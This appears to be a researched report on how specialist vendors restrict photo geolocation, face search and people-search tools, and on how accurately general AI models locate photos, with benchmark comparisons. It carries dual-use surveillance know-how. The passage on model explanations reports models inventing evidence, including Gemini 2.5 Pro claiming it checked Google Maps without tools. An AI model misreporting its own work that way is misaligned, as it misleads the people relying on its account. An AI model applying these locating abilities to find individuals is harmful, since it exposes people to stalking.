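# Photo Location, Face Recognition and Profiling by General AI Assistants, and the Specialist Tools That Restrict Access to Them

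## What do specialist vendors sell, and why do they restrict who can use it?

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is the gathering of information from material that anyone can lawfully see, such as social media posts, street maps, satellite pictures, company registers and court files. Journalists use it to work out where someone filmed an air strike, police to trace suspects, and stalkers to find people who have moved to get away from them. It needs no warrant or hacking. For most of its history it was limited by labour, since learning to locate a holiday photo from its kerbstones and trees usually takes years.

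Specialist companies now sell software for three parts of this work. Photo geolocation uses visible details such as plants, road surfaces and building styles to estimate where the photographer stood, without the GPS coordinates that a phone may attach to the file. Face search takes a photo of a stranger and looks for the same face in a stored collection of pictures, called a gallery. Galleries range from perhaps a few thousand mugshots at a small police force to tens of billions of pictures copied from the web in the largest commercial one. Personal-file services, which Americans call people search, combine public records with commercial data so that users can look up a person's addresses, relatives, cars and employers from a name or phone number.

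Many of these products are restricted tools, which vendors sell only to certain buyers, such as police forces, government agencies or vetted firms. General assistants are AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, that companies sell to the public for any purpose. They can now do some of the specialists' work for anyone with an account. How much that matters depends partly on why the vendors restricted access, and their own conduct provides mixed evidence about their reasons.

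### Photo location: GeoSpy and PIGEON

GeoSpy began with no restrictions. *AI-enabled geolocation* (Silverman, 2025) traces it to a Reddit post from about 2023, in which Daniel Heinen offered a tool that could work out where a photo was taken with "no exif or metadata needed". (EXIF is data that a camera writes into an image file, sometimes including coordinates.) Heinen was then an AI research engineer at a defence company, and GeoSpy was a side project with his twin brothers.

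The fullest account of what followed is *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use to Geolocate*, published in January 2025 by the technology news site 404 Media. Heinen's team had been building a tool to extract information from profile pictures scraped off the web, and found that the files no longer carried any metadata. They then found a study on locating photos from their visible features, and built GeoSpy to demonstrate what that research made possible. They did not expect many people to use it, but within months YouTubers were setting it increasingly hard challenges. It correctly identified South Africa as the location of one picture showing a road and a featureless field.

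The public version was good but not precise. Reporters at 404 Media opened a free account that January and uploaded a picture of a man harassing a woman in a driverless taxi. GeoSpy correctly identified the city as San Francisco, helped by a legible hotel sign. It also correctly identified New York City from grainy security-camera footage of the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson. But it wrongly located a photo of the Los Angeles fires in Huntington Beach.

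Some members of GeoSpy's Discord chat server asked for help finding where a "friend" worked or where particular YouTubers lived, and some asked for help stalking specific women. Other members often shut these requests down, and so did Heinen. When one user joked about being paid to stalk people as a private investigator, Heinen replied, "Not in my server". Another asked whether GeoSpy could add imagery of hotel rooms and car interiors. Heinen said it could, but that there were potential problems, and when pressed said these were mostly stalking.

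A day after 404 Media asked Heinen for comment, GeoSpy's free public version was gone. The website then offered access, on request, "exclusively to qualified law enforcement agencies, enterprise users and government entities". Heinen did not reply to the reporters and has given no reason for closing the free version that day.

Safety may have been part of the reason for closing the public demo, but the company was already moving towards selling to the police. Heinen had left his job in May 2024 to work on GeoSpy full time, and told the Discord in July that something for law enforcement was coming. In September he called the public site a demo and added, "The real work is the law enforcement models." A month later, according to emails that 404 Media obtained, a robbery-homicide officer in Los Angeles, where the police later bought access, as they did in Miami-Dade, asked for a single licence.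 By January, Heinen gave up little by closing the demo. heise online's *Graylark closes public access to AI tool for geolocation* describes GeoSpy as a product for the authorities from the start, which does not fit Heinen's account of a hobby that grew.

The closure may also have been less complete than the new wording suggests. SlashGear's *What Is GeoSpy AI & How Does It Work?*, a guide online by April 2025, lists a basic tier called GeoSpy Plus for "hobbyists and OSINT enthusiasts". This tier was accurate to the city or region, and a professional tier was more exact. By August, Silverman found that the free version was gone and the professional one was aimed mainly at police.

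Researchers at Stanford University also restricted access to a photo-location model, though they had nothing to sell. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta, Alberti and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that locates Street View images well enough to win all six matches against one of the world's best players of GeoGuessr, an online game of guessing where such images were taken. The researchers decided not to release the model's weights, the learned numbers the model needs to run, and to release their code only for academic validation. On the *PIGEON* project page, they add that they also withhold the dataset and share access case by case where they judge the use socially beneficial, giving a criminal investigation with INTERPOL as their one example.

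PIGEON's developers said their reason was the risk of misuse, mostly in the future. No system of the time, including PIGEON, could reliably identify the street where a photo was taken. About 5% of PIGEON's guesses fell within a kilometre of the true location. The developers expected precision to improve and wanted other researchers to weigh the risk before it did. They also asked for particular scrutiny of military applications, and said that theirs was, to their knowledge, the first leading paper on the subject in five years without military funding.

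Withholding the weights is one of the clearest examples of restraint in the field, but its effect is less certain. The paper describes the method in full, and the model builds on CLIP, an image model that OpenAI had already made available for anyone to download. For a second, more general model, the group used geotagged Flickr photos and a Google collection of landmarks, both of which other researchers had used for years. Anyone copying the work would still have to train their own model, but withholding the weights did little to stop them. Three brothers had started GeoSpy itself from someone else's research study.

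### Face search: Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, collects pictures of faces from the web and turns each into a string of numbers that software can compare. According to the Department of the Interior (2026), an officer in the police arm of the US Bureau of Indian Affairs, a current customer, uploads a photo, and Clearview returns links to web pages where matching faces appear. The department treats every result as a lead that staff must verify before anyone acts on it. Clearview counted more than 50 billion photos in its gallery when Fortune (2024) reported on it, and Biometric Update's company profile, *Clearview AI*, now puts the total above 70 billion.

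The rules on who may search it are narrow. In its terms of service, Clearview AI (2024) defines a customer as a government agency doing law enforcement, national security, public defence or similar official work, or a contractor acting for one. Each agency appoints an administrator who approves individual users. Those users must complete training before they search, may search only for official purposes, and may not look up anyone they know to live in Illinois. If Clearview suspects misuse, the customer must cooperate with an audit. (The company also sells a product called Galleries, a private collection that a customer uploads and that Clearview keeps apart from its own. Both are galleries in the ordinary sense of the word.)

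Clearview AI used to have looser limits on who could use its tool. An undated earlier version of its *Code of Conduct* offers the tool to "law enforcement and security professionals" who want to reduce "crime, fraud, and risk", a description that covers much of the private sector. The Austrian privacy group noyb names Walmart and Bank of America among past users.

A lawsuit led to limits on who can use Clearview AI's database. In May 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union and five other organisations sued the company under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a private company to obtain a person's written consent before it collects their faceprint. The parties settled, and the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022) permanently bars Clearview from giving private companies or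 individuals access to the database anywhere in the United States, paid or free, unless they fall within the act's exemptions or meet its consent rules. Government employees may not use it on their own behalf either. Until May 2027, Clearview also may not serve Illinois state and local agencies, including the police.

The ACLU therefore describes the ban as covering "most" businesses. Clearview admitted no wrongdoing, and it can ask the court to lift the permanent ban if legislators change the law enough to allow private sales. Its current terms are stricter than the order in one respect, because the only private buyers they allow are government contractors. A separate nationwide class action is still unresolved. Bilyk (2026), in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn't represent everyone involved, judges say*, reported in July that a federal appeals court had thrown out the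 settlement in that case. The order in the ACLU's case still stands.

European regulators have acted against Clearview's face database as well as the customers who buy access to it. The Italian and Greek authorities each fined the company €20 million, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in September 2024. With the French penalties, noyb puts the total at roughly €100 million. The Austrian authority found an infringement and ordered Clearview to erase the complainant's data, according to the EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023). These decisions have had very little effect. According to noyb, Clearview ignored them rather than contesting them. In 2025 an Italian commissioner was still working with US authorities to notify the company of its fine, which Biometric Update reported as unpaid. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where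 the law allows prosecutors to pursue managers personally. Noyb is an adversary of Clearview, but the unpaid Italian fine supports its account.

Clearview decided to fight its case in Britain, where its choice of customers has become part of the legal argument. The Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million in May 2022, but a tribunal held the next year that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) explains that a higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025. It held that Clearview's processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and that serving foreign police and governments does not put a company beyond the reach of UK data protection law. Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard three days of argument from 19 October 2026.

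*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Privacy International, a charity supporting the Commissioner, told the court that only governments can claim a government's exemption, and that a private firm does not gain one by working for them. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's position that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that a deletion order could end its business. No report of a judgment had appeared by early December. Even if the Commissioner wins, the fine goes back to the lower tribunal, so Clearview may not owe anything for some time.

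### The open site, and two companies that held back

Anyone who could pay was able to search faces on PimEyes while Clearview was arguing about which governments it could serve. A subscription costs $29.99 a month, and GZERO Media's *Your face is all over the internet* reported a price of about $300 for unlimited access with "deep searches". CPO Magazine called the fee the only barrier to access, but it also reported that the results leave out photos from social networks such as Facebook and Instagram.

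PimEyes also restricts use through its terms, which permit people to search only for themselves. The company describes a breach as "tantamount to violating the law". In a letter to the company's owner, the US senator Marsha Blackburn pointed out that people who want to be removed from PimEyes must send government-issued identification, and asked what the company does to check that users are searching for their own face (Blackburn, 2025). She wrote after press reports that activists had used the site to name at least 20 US immigration officers. Blackburn is not neutral in that dispute, but the case shows that people can search for others on PimEyes despite its terms.

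Google and Facebook could have built larger face recognition systems than the specialist vendors, and both developed the technology without releasing it. In 2011 Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, told a conference that the company had developed face search for phones and then withheld it. He said it was the only technology he knew of that Google had built and decided to stop. The New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill revealed in 2023 that Facebook engineers had demonstrated a phone strapped to a baseball cap in early 2017 that spoke the names of people in the room. In 2021 Facebook shut down the feature that suggested names for faces in users' photos and promised to delete the face templates of more than a billion people. By then it had agreed to pay $650 million to settle a suit under the same Illinois act that Clearview was sued under.

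### Personal files and the permitted purpose

American people-search databases face a different kind of restriction. Under three federal statutes, access depends on the reason for a search as much as on the buyer. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 allows companies that compile reports for decisions on credit, jobs, insurance or housing to release them only for a "permissible purpose". The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 limits the use of names and addresses in state motor-vehicle records to fourteen allowed purposes. Congress passed it after a stalker obtained the actress Rebecca Schaeffer's address from California's records through a private investigator and murdered her in 1989. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 limits the reuse of data that people give their banks, including much of the identifying information at the top of a credit file.

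LexisNexis, TransUnion and Thomson Reuters all sell databases built partly on such records. They vet a customer's business before opening an account, and the user then selects a legal purpose for a search. These checks keep out casual buyers but do much less to stop an authorised user from selecting a false purpose, which the vendor can detect only by auditing searches afterwards.

The rules depend on where the data came from, regardless of how the finished file could be used. Sites such as Spokeo and BeenVerified compile addresses, relatives and phone numbers from sources outside these statutes. They sell the results to anyone who pays and agrees not to use them to screen tenants or job applicants, a condition that does not stop a stalker from buying them.

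The three services are also becoming less distinct. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, described a Clearview prototype that could follow a face match with automated research on the person's online identity, background and associates.

### Law, reputation, price and fear of misuse

Law is the most clearly documented of vendors' four motives for restricting access. Clearview's terms closely follow the Illinois order and mention the state by name, and people-search companies ask for a purpose because statutes require it. But these laws protect particular kinds of data, such as faceprints and driving records. No comparable US statute governs guessing where a street photo was taken, so GeoSpy's restriction was voluntary and its owner could reverse it.

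A concern for reputation is harder to prove, because companies rarely admit to it. The timing at GeoSpy suggests it played a part. Heinen had known about the stalking requests for some time and had dealt with them one by one, but in January 2025 a reporter started asking questions. Facebook and Google also had much more to lose from being known as the company that ended anonymity in public than Clearview, a start-up few people had heard of before 2020. That probably explains who released face search better than any difference in engineering does.

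Pricing can lead vendors to restrict access in two ways. A free demo attracts customers to a professional product but then competes with it, which gives the vendor a reason to close the demo. GeoSpy's closure fits that pattern, though nobody at the company has described it that way. PimEyes restricts access by charging for it, which deters the idly curious more than the obsessed.

Fear of misuse was real in at least two cases. The Stanford group had no product to protect, and Heinen named stalking as the danger when a user suggested a feature that would have made his tool more useful. Vendors who act on this fear nearly always limit access to the police, which addresses only some of the misuse. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told 404 Media that he worried about authorised officers who build location databases of people not suspected of anything,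 or who arrest the wrong person based on a bad guess.

The four motives led vendors to set different restrictions, and the sector never had a common rule. A person whom Clearview turned away could go to PimEyes, and one who could not give LexisNexis a lawful purpose could go to Spokeo. They would get a poorer product. PimEyes leaves out social networks, and the open people-search sites lack the protected records. The public version of GeoSpy could place a photo only to about city level, while the police version can in some cases find the building from a photo taken indoors. The restrictions kept the best data and the most precise results for approved buyers, but for much of the time anyone could buy cruder versions of all three types of service.

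## How does a general model work out where a photo was taken?

Between 2008 and 2023, researchers built specialist systems that learned to match what a photo shows to a position on the Earth, using large collections of geotagged photos (photos with known coordinates). General assistants instead pick out clues in the picture and combine them with facts about the world, which they learned from training that mostly had nothing to do with geolocation.

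### Matching a photo against a library

The first modern attempt to locate photos from anywhere in the world was IM2GPS, which James Hays and Alexei Efros published in 2008. It used hand-designed visual features to find the closest match to a new photo in a library of geotagged ones. This works where the library has plenty of similar pictures, as it will for the Eiffel Tower but probably won't for a farm track in Paraguay.

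Covering the whole planet this way would take an impossibly large library. According to *PIGEON*, many later researchers limited the task to single cities, such as Orlando and Pittsburgh, or to one kind of scenery, such as deserts or beaches.

### Dividing the globe into cells

*PlaNet* (2016) describes how Google researchers divided the Earth's surface into cells and trained a neural network on millions of geotagged photos to predict which cell a new photo came from. This avoided predicting latitude and longitude directly, which networks had struggled to do. It also allowed the model to represent uncertainty by giving each cell a probability. For a beach photo from southern California, PlaNet gave the highest probability to the right area and some to similar beaches in Mexico and the Mediterranean.

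With large cells, a model can pick the right one and still be far off, because it answers with a point near the middle. Smaller cells reduce this error, but the model then has more cells to choose between and fewer training photos for each. Early systems also treated the cells as unrelated categories, so a guess in a neighboring cell counted as just as wrong as one on another continent.

PIGEON, the Stanford model, deals with each of these problems. Its developers built the cells from administrative districts, merging neighbouring districts until each cell held enough training photos but never merging across a national border. Road markings and signs change at borders, and many boundaries follow rivers or mountain ranges, where the landscape changes too. If a district held too many photos, the software split it around the spots where they clustered.

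They then gave the model partial credit for near misses. During training, each cell has a target value:

y = exp(−(d − d₀) / 75)

Here d is the distance in kilometres from the photo's true location to the centre of that cell, and d₀ is the distance to the centre of the correct cell. The correct cell gets a value of 1, a cell whose centre is 75 km farther away gets about 0.37, and one 750 km farther away gets almost 0. These values teach the model which cells are neighbours. Adding them to a basic version of the system cut the average error from 990 km to 877 km.

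PIGEON processes images with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions. The Stanford group continued that training with captions they generated from data about each location, such as "In this location, people drive on the left side of the road." Other captions gave the region, climate, compass direction or month. The group included the month so that the model would not place every snowy photo at a polar latitude.

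PIGEON uses four pictures that together cover the full circle around a spot, and averages the numbers that CLIP produces for them. Using four pictures instead of one reduced the error more than any other step, from a median of 131 km to 61 km. PIGEON then picks the five most probable cells and compares the new pictures with clusters of training photos inside them. It chooses a cluster based on both this similarity and the cells' probabilities, and returns the coordinates of the most similar place in that cluster.

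This last step raised the share of guesses within a kilometre from 1.3% to 4.8%. It is essentially the library search of 2008, limited to a few promising areas. PIGEON can therefore only answer with one of the 100,000 places in its training data.

### Matching a photo to coordinates

*GeoCLIP* (Vivanco Cepeda, Nayak and Shah, 2023) also searches a library, but one of coordinates instead of photos, and it does not use cells. Coordinates are free to collect, so the library can include places that nobody has photographed.

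GeoCLIP has two networks. One turns a photo into a list of 512 numbers, and the other turns a latitude and longitude into a list of the same length. Training on 4.7 million Flickr photos adjusts the networks until a photo's list resembles the list for the place where the photo was taken and differs from the lists for other places. To locate a new photo, GeoCLIP compares the photo's list with the lists for 100,000 or more coordinates and picks the coordinates with the most similar list.

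Two streets a kilometre apart have almost the same latitude and longitude, so a plain network tends not to distinguish them. In the researchers' tests, a version that used raw coordinates placed only 0.13% of photos within a kilometre of their true location. The researchers therefore converted the coordinates into sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, with slow waves to separate large regions and fast ones to separate streets. With three sets of waves and some other changes, the share of photos placed within a kilometre rose to 14%.

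GeoCLIP can also match words to places, because CLIP had already learned to link pictures with text. Given the word "Desert", it highlights the world's deserts on a map. General assistants depend on a similar link between words, pictures and places, but they don't need to search a list of coordinates.

### Reading clues and recalling facts

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. The Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University describe a common design in *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One network converts the image into numbers, a small adapter translates those into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer.

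The model infers a location from what it learned in training, without looking it up. Its information about places comes from the text and captioned pictures in its training data, and is stored in the same parameters as everything else it has learned. If enough web pages connect a certain kind of roadside post with Austria, a photo of that post makes "Austria" a more likely answer. Other clues in the photo then raise or lower that likelihood.

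Expert GeoGuessr players use the same sort of evidence. For *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), three top players, including the reigning world champion, wrote down their reasoning for 500 scenes. They mentioned infrastructure such as poles and bollards most often, followed by vegetation and architecture. One recognised Norway by the long dashes along the edge of a road, since Sweden's are short.

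Some clues narrow the search much further than others. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had models list the clues in a photo and then work from a broad region down to an exact spot. The models got the region mostly from general features of the scene, while the exact spot depended much more on small, distinctive local details. When the researchers altered a few of those details to suggest a similar-looking place elsewhere, but left the general scene alone, the share of photos that GPT-5-mini placed within a kilometre of the true location fell from 17% to 2.5%. This is better evidence of which clues a model uses than the model's own explanation, because changing the details changed the answer.

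Working through the clues in writing seems to help, but only up to a point. In *Geolocation with Real Human Gameplay Data* (2025), a method that had a model reason from clue to clue beat both general models and specialist systems on photos from an online guessing game. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied how much reasoning three OpenAI models did before answering. Going from low to medium improved their street-level answers, but going from medium to high added nothing on average. In one case, GLM-4.5V identified the right territory from the coastline, then rejected it after further reasoning.

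A model's written explanation is also an unreliable record of how it reached its answer. Talreja and colleagues found that models often went straight to a conclusion and then listed evidence for it, some of it invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed one photo in Ukraine, but wrote that it had confirmed the exact street on Google Maps, although it had no tools.

The researchers scored each explanation out of 100 by how closely it matched an expert's. The best model, GPT-4.1, averaged 44, while the experts averaged 57 when compared with one another. Some small open-weight models did little better than a language model that was given the location but not the photo. The experts' modest agreement shows that people can justify the same location in different ways, so a low score doesn't prove that the reasoning was bad, although inventing evidence is still a flaw.

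### Cropping, zooming and web search

The models in that study also missed small clues the experts had used, such as distant snow poles and the striped pattern on the end of a bridge. Talreja and colleagues suspect that some detail disappears when software shrinks a large image before the model processes it. Cropping and zooming can avoid this loss, because the model then processes part of the original image at a larger size.

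OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, could crop, rotate and zoom in on images while reasoning. TechSpot (2025) describes an informal test by TechCrunch in which o3 identified a Williamsburg speakeasy from a purple rhino head on its wall. The older GPT-4o, which could not reason with images in this way, guessed a pub in the UK. Zooming can settle a particular photo, but GPT-4o gave the same answer as o3 in most of the tests, and gave it faster, so much of the ability to locate photos predates zooming.

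Web search helps when a photo contains something to search for. Qian and colleagues tested models on two sets of images. The models chose between four countries, usually neighbours, for each of 500 panoramas. The other 310 images came from videos in which people work out a location step by step, and most required an answer at the level of a street or town. Search improved scores for the written answers on the second set by about 6.5% on average, relative to scores without search. It slightly lowered accuracy on the country questions, and GPT-4o did much worse on them with search. In one example, GPT-4o ignored the trees and fencing that had led it to the right answer without search.

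Even the street-level gain was uneven. GPT-5 improved on images from Bilibili, a Chinese video site, but got worse on those from YouTube. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the important features of one scene but then stopped searching too early. The test also has a weakness because the videos are public and reveal the answer, so a search might sometimes find the video itself.

Models can also use software to move around. *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026) placed 23 AI agents in Street View and let them explore before they answered. Agents that did well on tasks requiring knowledge of places did not necessarily do well on tasks requiring exploration. Many read the scene correctly but failed because they declined to answer or ran out of moves.

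### The Stags Head pub

Tests without tools show more clearly what the model itself contributes. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), researchers asked several models to locate Flickr photos, including one of a pub called the Stags Head, without metadata, image search or other help.

Claude Mythos 5, from the company's top class of models, combined its knowledge with clues in the picture and correctly placed the Stags Head pub in Cape Town. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, from the classes below, got stuck on a more famous Stags Head in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, while Opus 5's reasoning became confused and it answered Melbourne, Australia.

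The name alone was misleading, because more than one pub is called the Stags Head and the photo didn't show the best-known one. To avoid this mistake, a model needed to know that there was another Stags Head in Cape Town, or to see that the rest of the picture looked more like South Africa than New Zealand. Opus 5 probably noticed that something didn't fit New Zealand but had no better candidate, and thinking for longer would not have told it about the Cape Town pub.

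The median error fell from 181 km with Opus 5 to 47 km with Mythos 5, and Anthropic believes that better world knowledge and better vision account for most of the improvement between the two classes. Two other results in the same report support this. Opus 5 beat both of the Mythos models tested at writing software to steer a simulated drone into a target, so the Mythos models are not better at everything. Opus 5 and the Mythos models were also almost level at working out where people lived from their tweets when they had a search tool, whereas the large gap appeared with photos, when the clues were visual and the models could not look anything up.

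Memorisation is a less likely explanation. The Flickr pictures had been public for years, but Anthropic got a similar pattern of results with images from after the models' knowledge cutoff.

One pub photo, chosen as an illustration, can't show how much of the improvement comes from knowledge and how much from vision. Qian and colleagues came closer to separating the two by telling four models from 2024 and 2025 about one, two or three visual clues that people had already identified in each image. Scores generally rose with the number of clues, although GPT-4o's fell at times. The models apparently had the knowledge to interpret many of the clues but had not detected or used them without help. A similar test on Opus 5 could show whether it overlooked something in the pub photo or had never learned about the pub in Cape Town.

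The pub result is probably also relevant to Fable 5, a model that Anthropic sells to the public. In its safety documentation, Anthropic treats Mythos 5's results on resisting malicious attacks as applying "by extension" to Fable 5. Those tests did not cover photo location, but applying their results to both models suggests that Anthropic regards the two as closely related.

### Is the ability emergent?

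An emergent ability here means one that appears in a model without anyone having trained for it. This is easily confused with an ability that the developer knew about but didn't advertise. Many users first noticed in April 2025 how well o3 could locate photos, but OpenAI, whether or not it had trained for the ability, had written about it 19 months earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) listed geolocation as a privacy concern and noted that the model usually could not narrow a location down further than the city. After the o3 trend took off, a company spokesperson mentioned identifying locations in emergencies as one of the benefits of visual reasoning.

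CLIP is a good example of a model with an ability that nobody trained it for. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, explains that it was trained on unfiltered pairs of images and text from the internet. Web captions are full of place names, so CLIP learned about geography from them. *G^3* (2022) states that CLIP was not trained specifically for geolocation, and combines it with a specialist system to draw on CLIP's "world knowledge".

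GLM-4.5V is a counterexample. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* lists "GeoGuess" among the tasks used for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers. For this task, a language model checks the answer against the correct one. GLM-4.5V was later the strongest open-weight model in Qian and colleagues' tests, as one would expect if the training had worked. But the researchers had used open-weight models to filter out photos whose country was easy to identify, which may have disadvantaged some of its rivals.

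Training on other tasks could also make a model much better at locating photos, even if its developer never trains it to do so. The GLM team used 220 million images to teach its models to read text, which helps with street signs. It balanced its captioned pictures using a vocabulary rich in proper nouns, including place names. It also found that reinforcement learning on one kind of task improved performance on others.

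How Claude does this is still an open question. In its September report, Anthropic credits the improvement to world knowledge and vision, but does not discuss whether it trained the models on location data. Test scores can't settle this, because a model trained on a million geotagged photos and one trained only on captions could both place the pub in Cape Town.

Training a model specifically to locate photos is practical. Software can check a guess against the true location automatically, so the task suits reinforcement learning, and *GeoGuesser Bench* suggests using its Street View environment for this. The guessing-game dataset from 2025 contains another three million geotagged locations.

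## How accurately do general assistants locate photos?

The best general models of 2026 can place roughly one in four or five outdoor photos within a kilometre of the right spot, and about half within a few tens of kilometres. Accuracy is much higher in some tests and much lower in others, mostly because researchers choose different photos and score the guesses differently.

### Scoring a guess

Most tests start by measuring how far each guess is from where the photographer stood. There are several ways to summarise these distances across the photos.

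Half of a model's guesses are off by less than its median distance error. A few guesses on the wrong continent barely change the median but can greatly increase the average. However, the median describes only the middle of the results, so a model with a median error of 200 km might find the right street for 5% of photos or for 20%.

Researchers therefore also count how many guesses land within a set distance. *PIGEON* uses five distances, from 1 km (roughly the right street) to 2,500 km (the right continent), including 25 km (the right city). The share of guesses within 1 km is the most relevant to privacy, although 1 km is still a loose standard. A circle with a 1 km radius covers about three square kilometres, which is home to more than 20,000 people in a city as dense as San Francisco.

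GeoGuessr awards up to 5,000 points for each guess. The Stanford group worked out the approximate formula for the game's world map by recording results as they played:

score = 5000 × exp(−x / 1492.7)

Here x is the error in kilometres. The score halves with roughly every 1,035 km.

| Error | GeoGuessr score | Area of a circle with that radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 m | 4,998 | 0.8 km² |
| 5 km | 4,983 | 79 km² |
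| 200 km | 4,373 | 126,000 km² |
| 2,000 km | 1,309 | 12.5 million km² |

Cutting an error from 5 km to 500 m makes the area to search 100 times smaller but adds only 15 points, or 0.3% of the maximum. Cutting one from 2,000 km to 200 km adds more than 3,000 points. This scoring is reasonable for a game in which many players struggle to find the right country. But for somebody looking for a particular home, a guess that is 200 km off is about as useless as one that is 2,000 km off, while being 500 m off instead of 5 km may determine whether they find it.

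The same thing happens with real results. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang and Cheng, 2025) tested several models on 300 Street View panoramas from large cities. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4,725 points, about 6% more than Alibaba's QvQ-Max, which averaged 4,456. But Gemini placed 49% of the panoramas within 1 km of their true location, compared with 28% for QvQ-Max.

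Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group that specialises in open-source research, designed a different score to address this problem. *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (Postma and Ramalho, 2026) describes a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100 on which every tenfold reduction in error counts equally, so going from 5 km to 500 m adds as many points as going from 500 km to 50 km. Postma and Ramalho use the GeoGuessr score to see which models find the general area, and the logarithmic score to see which ones pinpoint the location.

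An average of logarithmic scores can still hide whether any guess was close. Two guesses that are each 10 km out have the same average as one guess 1 km out and another 100 km out, but only the second pair includes a guess that finds the neighbourhood. The share of guesses within 1 km is easier to interpret than either score as a measure of how well an assistant can find a home.

### Anthropic's 6,000 Flickr photos

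Anthropic ran one of the largest tests of recent models in September 2026. The test used 6,000 precisely geotagged photos, balanced by continent, from YFCC100M, a public collection of Flickr pictures. Researchers first removed images that nobody could locate, such as drawings and extreme close-ups. Each model received one still image at a time and had no tools.

| Model | Median distance error | Share within 1 km |
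| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |

With 6,000 photos, chance could shift each share by about one percentage point either way. The two Mythos models are therefore practically tied at 1 km, and both are clearly ahead of Opus 5.

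Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has the same median error as Sonnet 5, but it placed about 1.7 times as many photos within 1 km. At that distance it nearly matched Opus 5, whose median error is less than half as large. It probably recognises many specific places but guesses badly when it doesn't recognise one. Someone trying to find a house would care about how often it recognises places, and anyone can download Kimi K3.

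The Stanford group's second model, PIGEOTTO, offers a rough comparison with a specialist system. It was trained on more than four million Flickr photos. On two sets of Flickr photos, it had median errors of 333 km and 383 km and placed about 10% within 1 km. Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 have about the same median error, and the Mythos models do far better.

The two sets of photos were not equally hard, however. The Stanford group left in pictures with almost no clues, including a water bottle and a buoy at sea, while Anthropic filtered such pictures out. The filter could account for much of the difference in medians. If about 40% of PIGEOTTO's photos were impossible to locate, removing them would lower its median to around 37 km as well. But even then it would place only about 18% within 1 km, which matches Opus 5 and is below either Mythos model. PIGEOTTO also had an advantage, because most of its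 test photos were taken less than 100 metres from a training photo.

General models have therefore at least caught up with PIGEOTTO at finding the right neighbourhood, and have probably overtaken it. Talreja and colleagues similarly judged from the wider literature that vision-language models roughly match purpose-built systems without extra training.

### Is this "approaching superhuman"?

Anthropic concluded that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". It acknowledges that it had no human results for its own photos, so it used some from *PIGEON*. In 458 GeoGuessr matches, players in the game's Champion Division, the top 0.01%, had a median error of 151 km. The median was 174 km in the Master Division and 1,714 km in the Gold Division. Mythos Preview's error is about a quarter of the champions', and Opus 5's is close to that of the Master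 Division.

Those players could turn around and move along the road in Street View, while Anthropic's models received one fixed picture. This difference favours the humans, so a model that beats them looks more impressive.

Other differences favour the models. The matches were duels, in which a player might have only 15 seconds left after the opponent guessed. The rounds also became harder as a match went on, which *PIGEON* gives as the reason its own error was larger in the matches than on its ordinary test set. With easier scenes and unlimited time, the human figure would be lower than 151 km, perhaps much lower.

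It is less clear whether the photos themselves favor the models or the players. People take Flickr pictures in cities and at famous sights, which are easier to locate than the many empty roads on Street View. But a Flickr photo may show a garden or a beach with none of the road signs, poles and markings that GeoGuessr players rely on. Since nobody has measured these effects, the gap between 37 km and 151 km doesn't prove that the models are better than the best players.

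Outperforming Champion Division players is also a less demanding standard than the word "superhuman" suggests. PIGEON, a specialist system, had already beaten them in the same matches years before Anthropic's test. The advance in 2026 was that a general-purpose model had a lower median error than the champions, though on different pictures.

Talreja and colleagues at Georgia Tech gave the same scenes to the models and to three expert players, including Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion. Georgia Tech (2026) reported 90% accuracy for the best model and 96% for the human team. It did not mention that these figures measure only whether the country was right, so an answer in the wrong half of Brazil would count as correct.

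In the paper's table, Casapu named the right country 97.3% of the time and the other two players 96.7% and 90.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 91.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 90.4% and GPT-5 88.4%, so both Gemini models beat one of the three experts. The humans had some small advantages, because they occasionally used a compass that the models didn't have and the researchers gave every model the same untuned prompt. Talreja and colleagues concluded that humans "still reign supreme", but by a small margin that probably depends on how the test is set up.

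These tests used models from 2025. Casapu thought that perhaps only a handful of players could still beat the top models, and that soon nobody might. He added that a strong model would be harder to play against than a human because it is consistent, while even top players make mistakes. His prediction is plausible but untested, because none of these tests compared the 2026 models with the top players on the same pictures.

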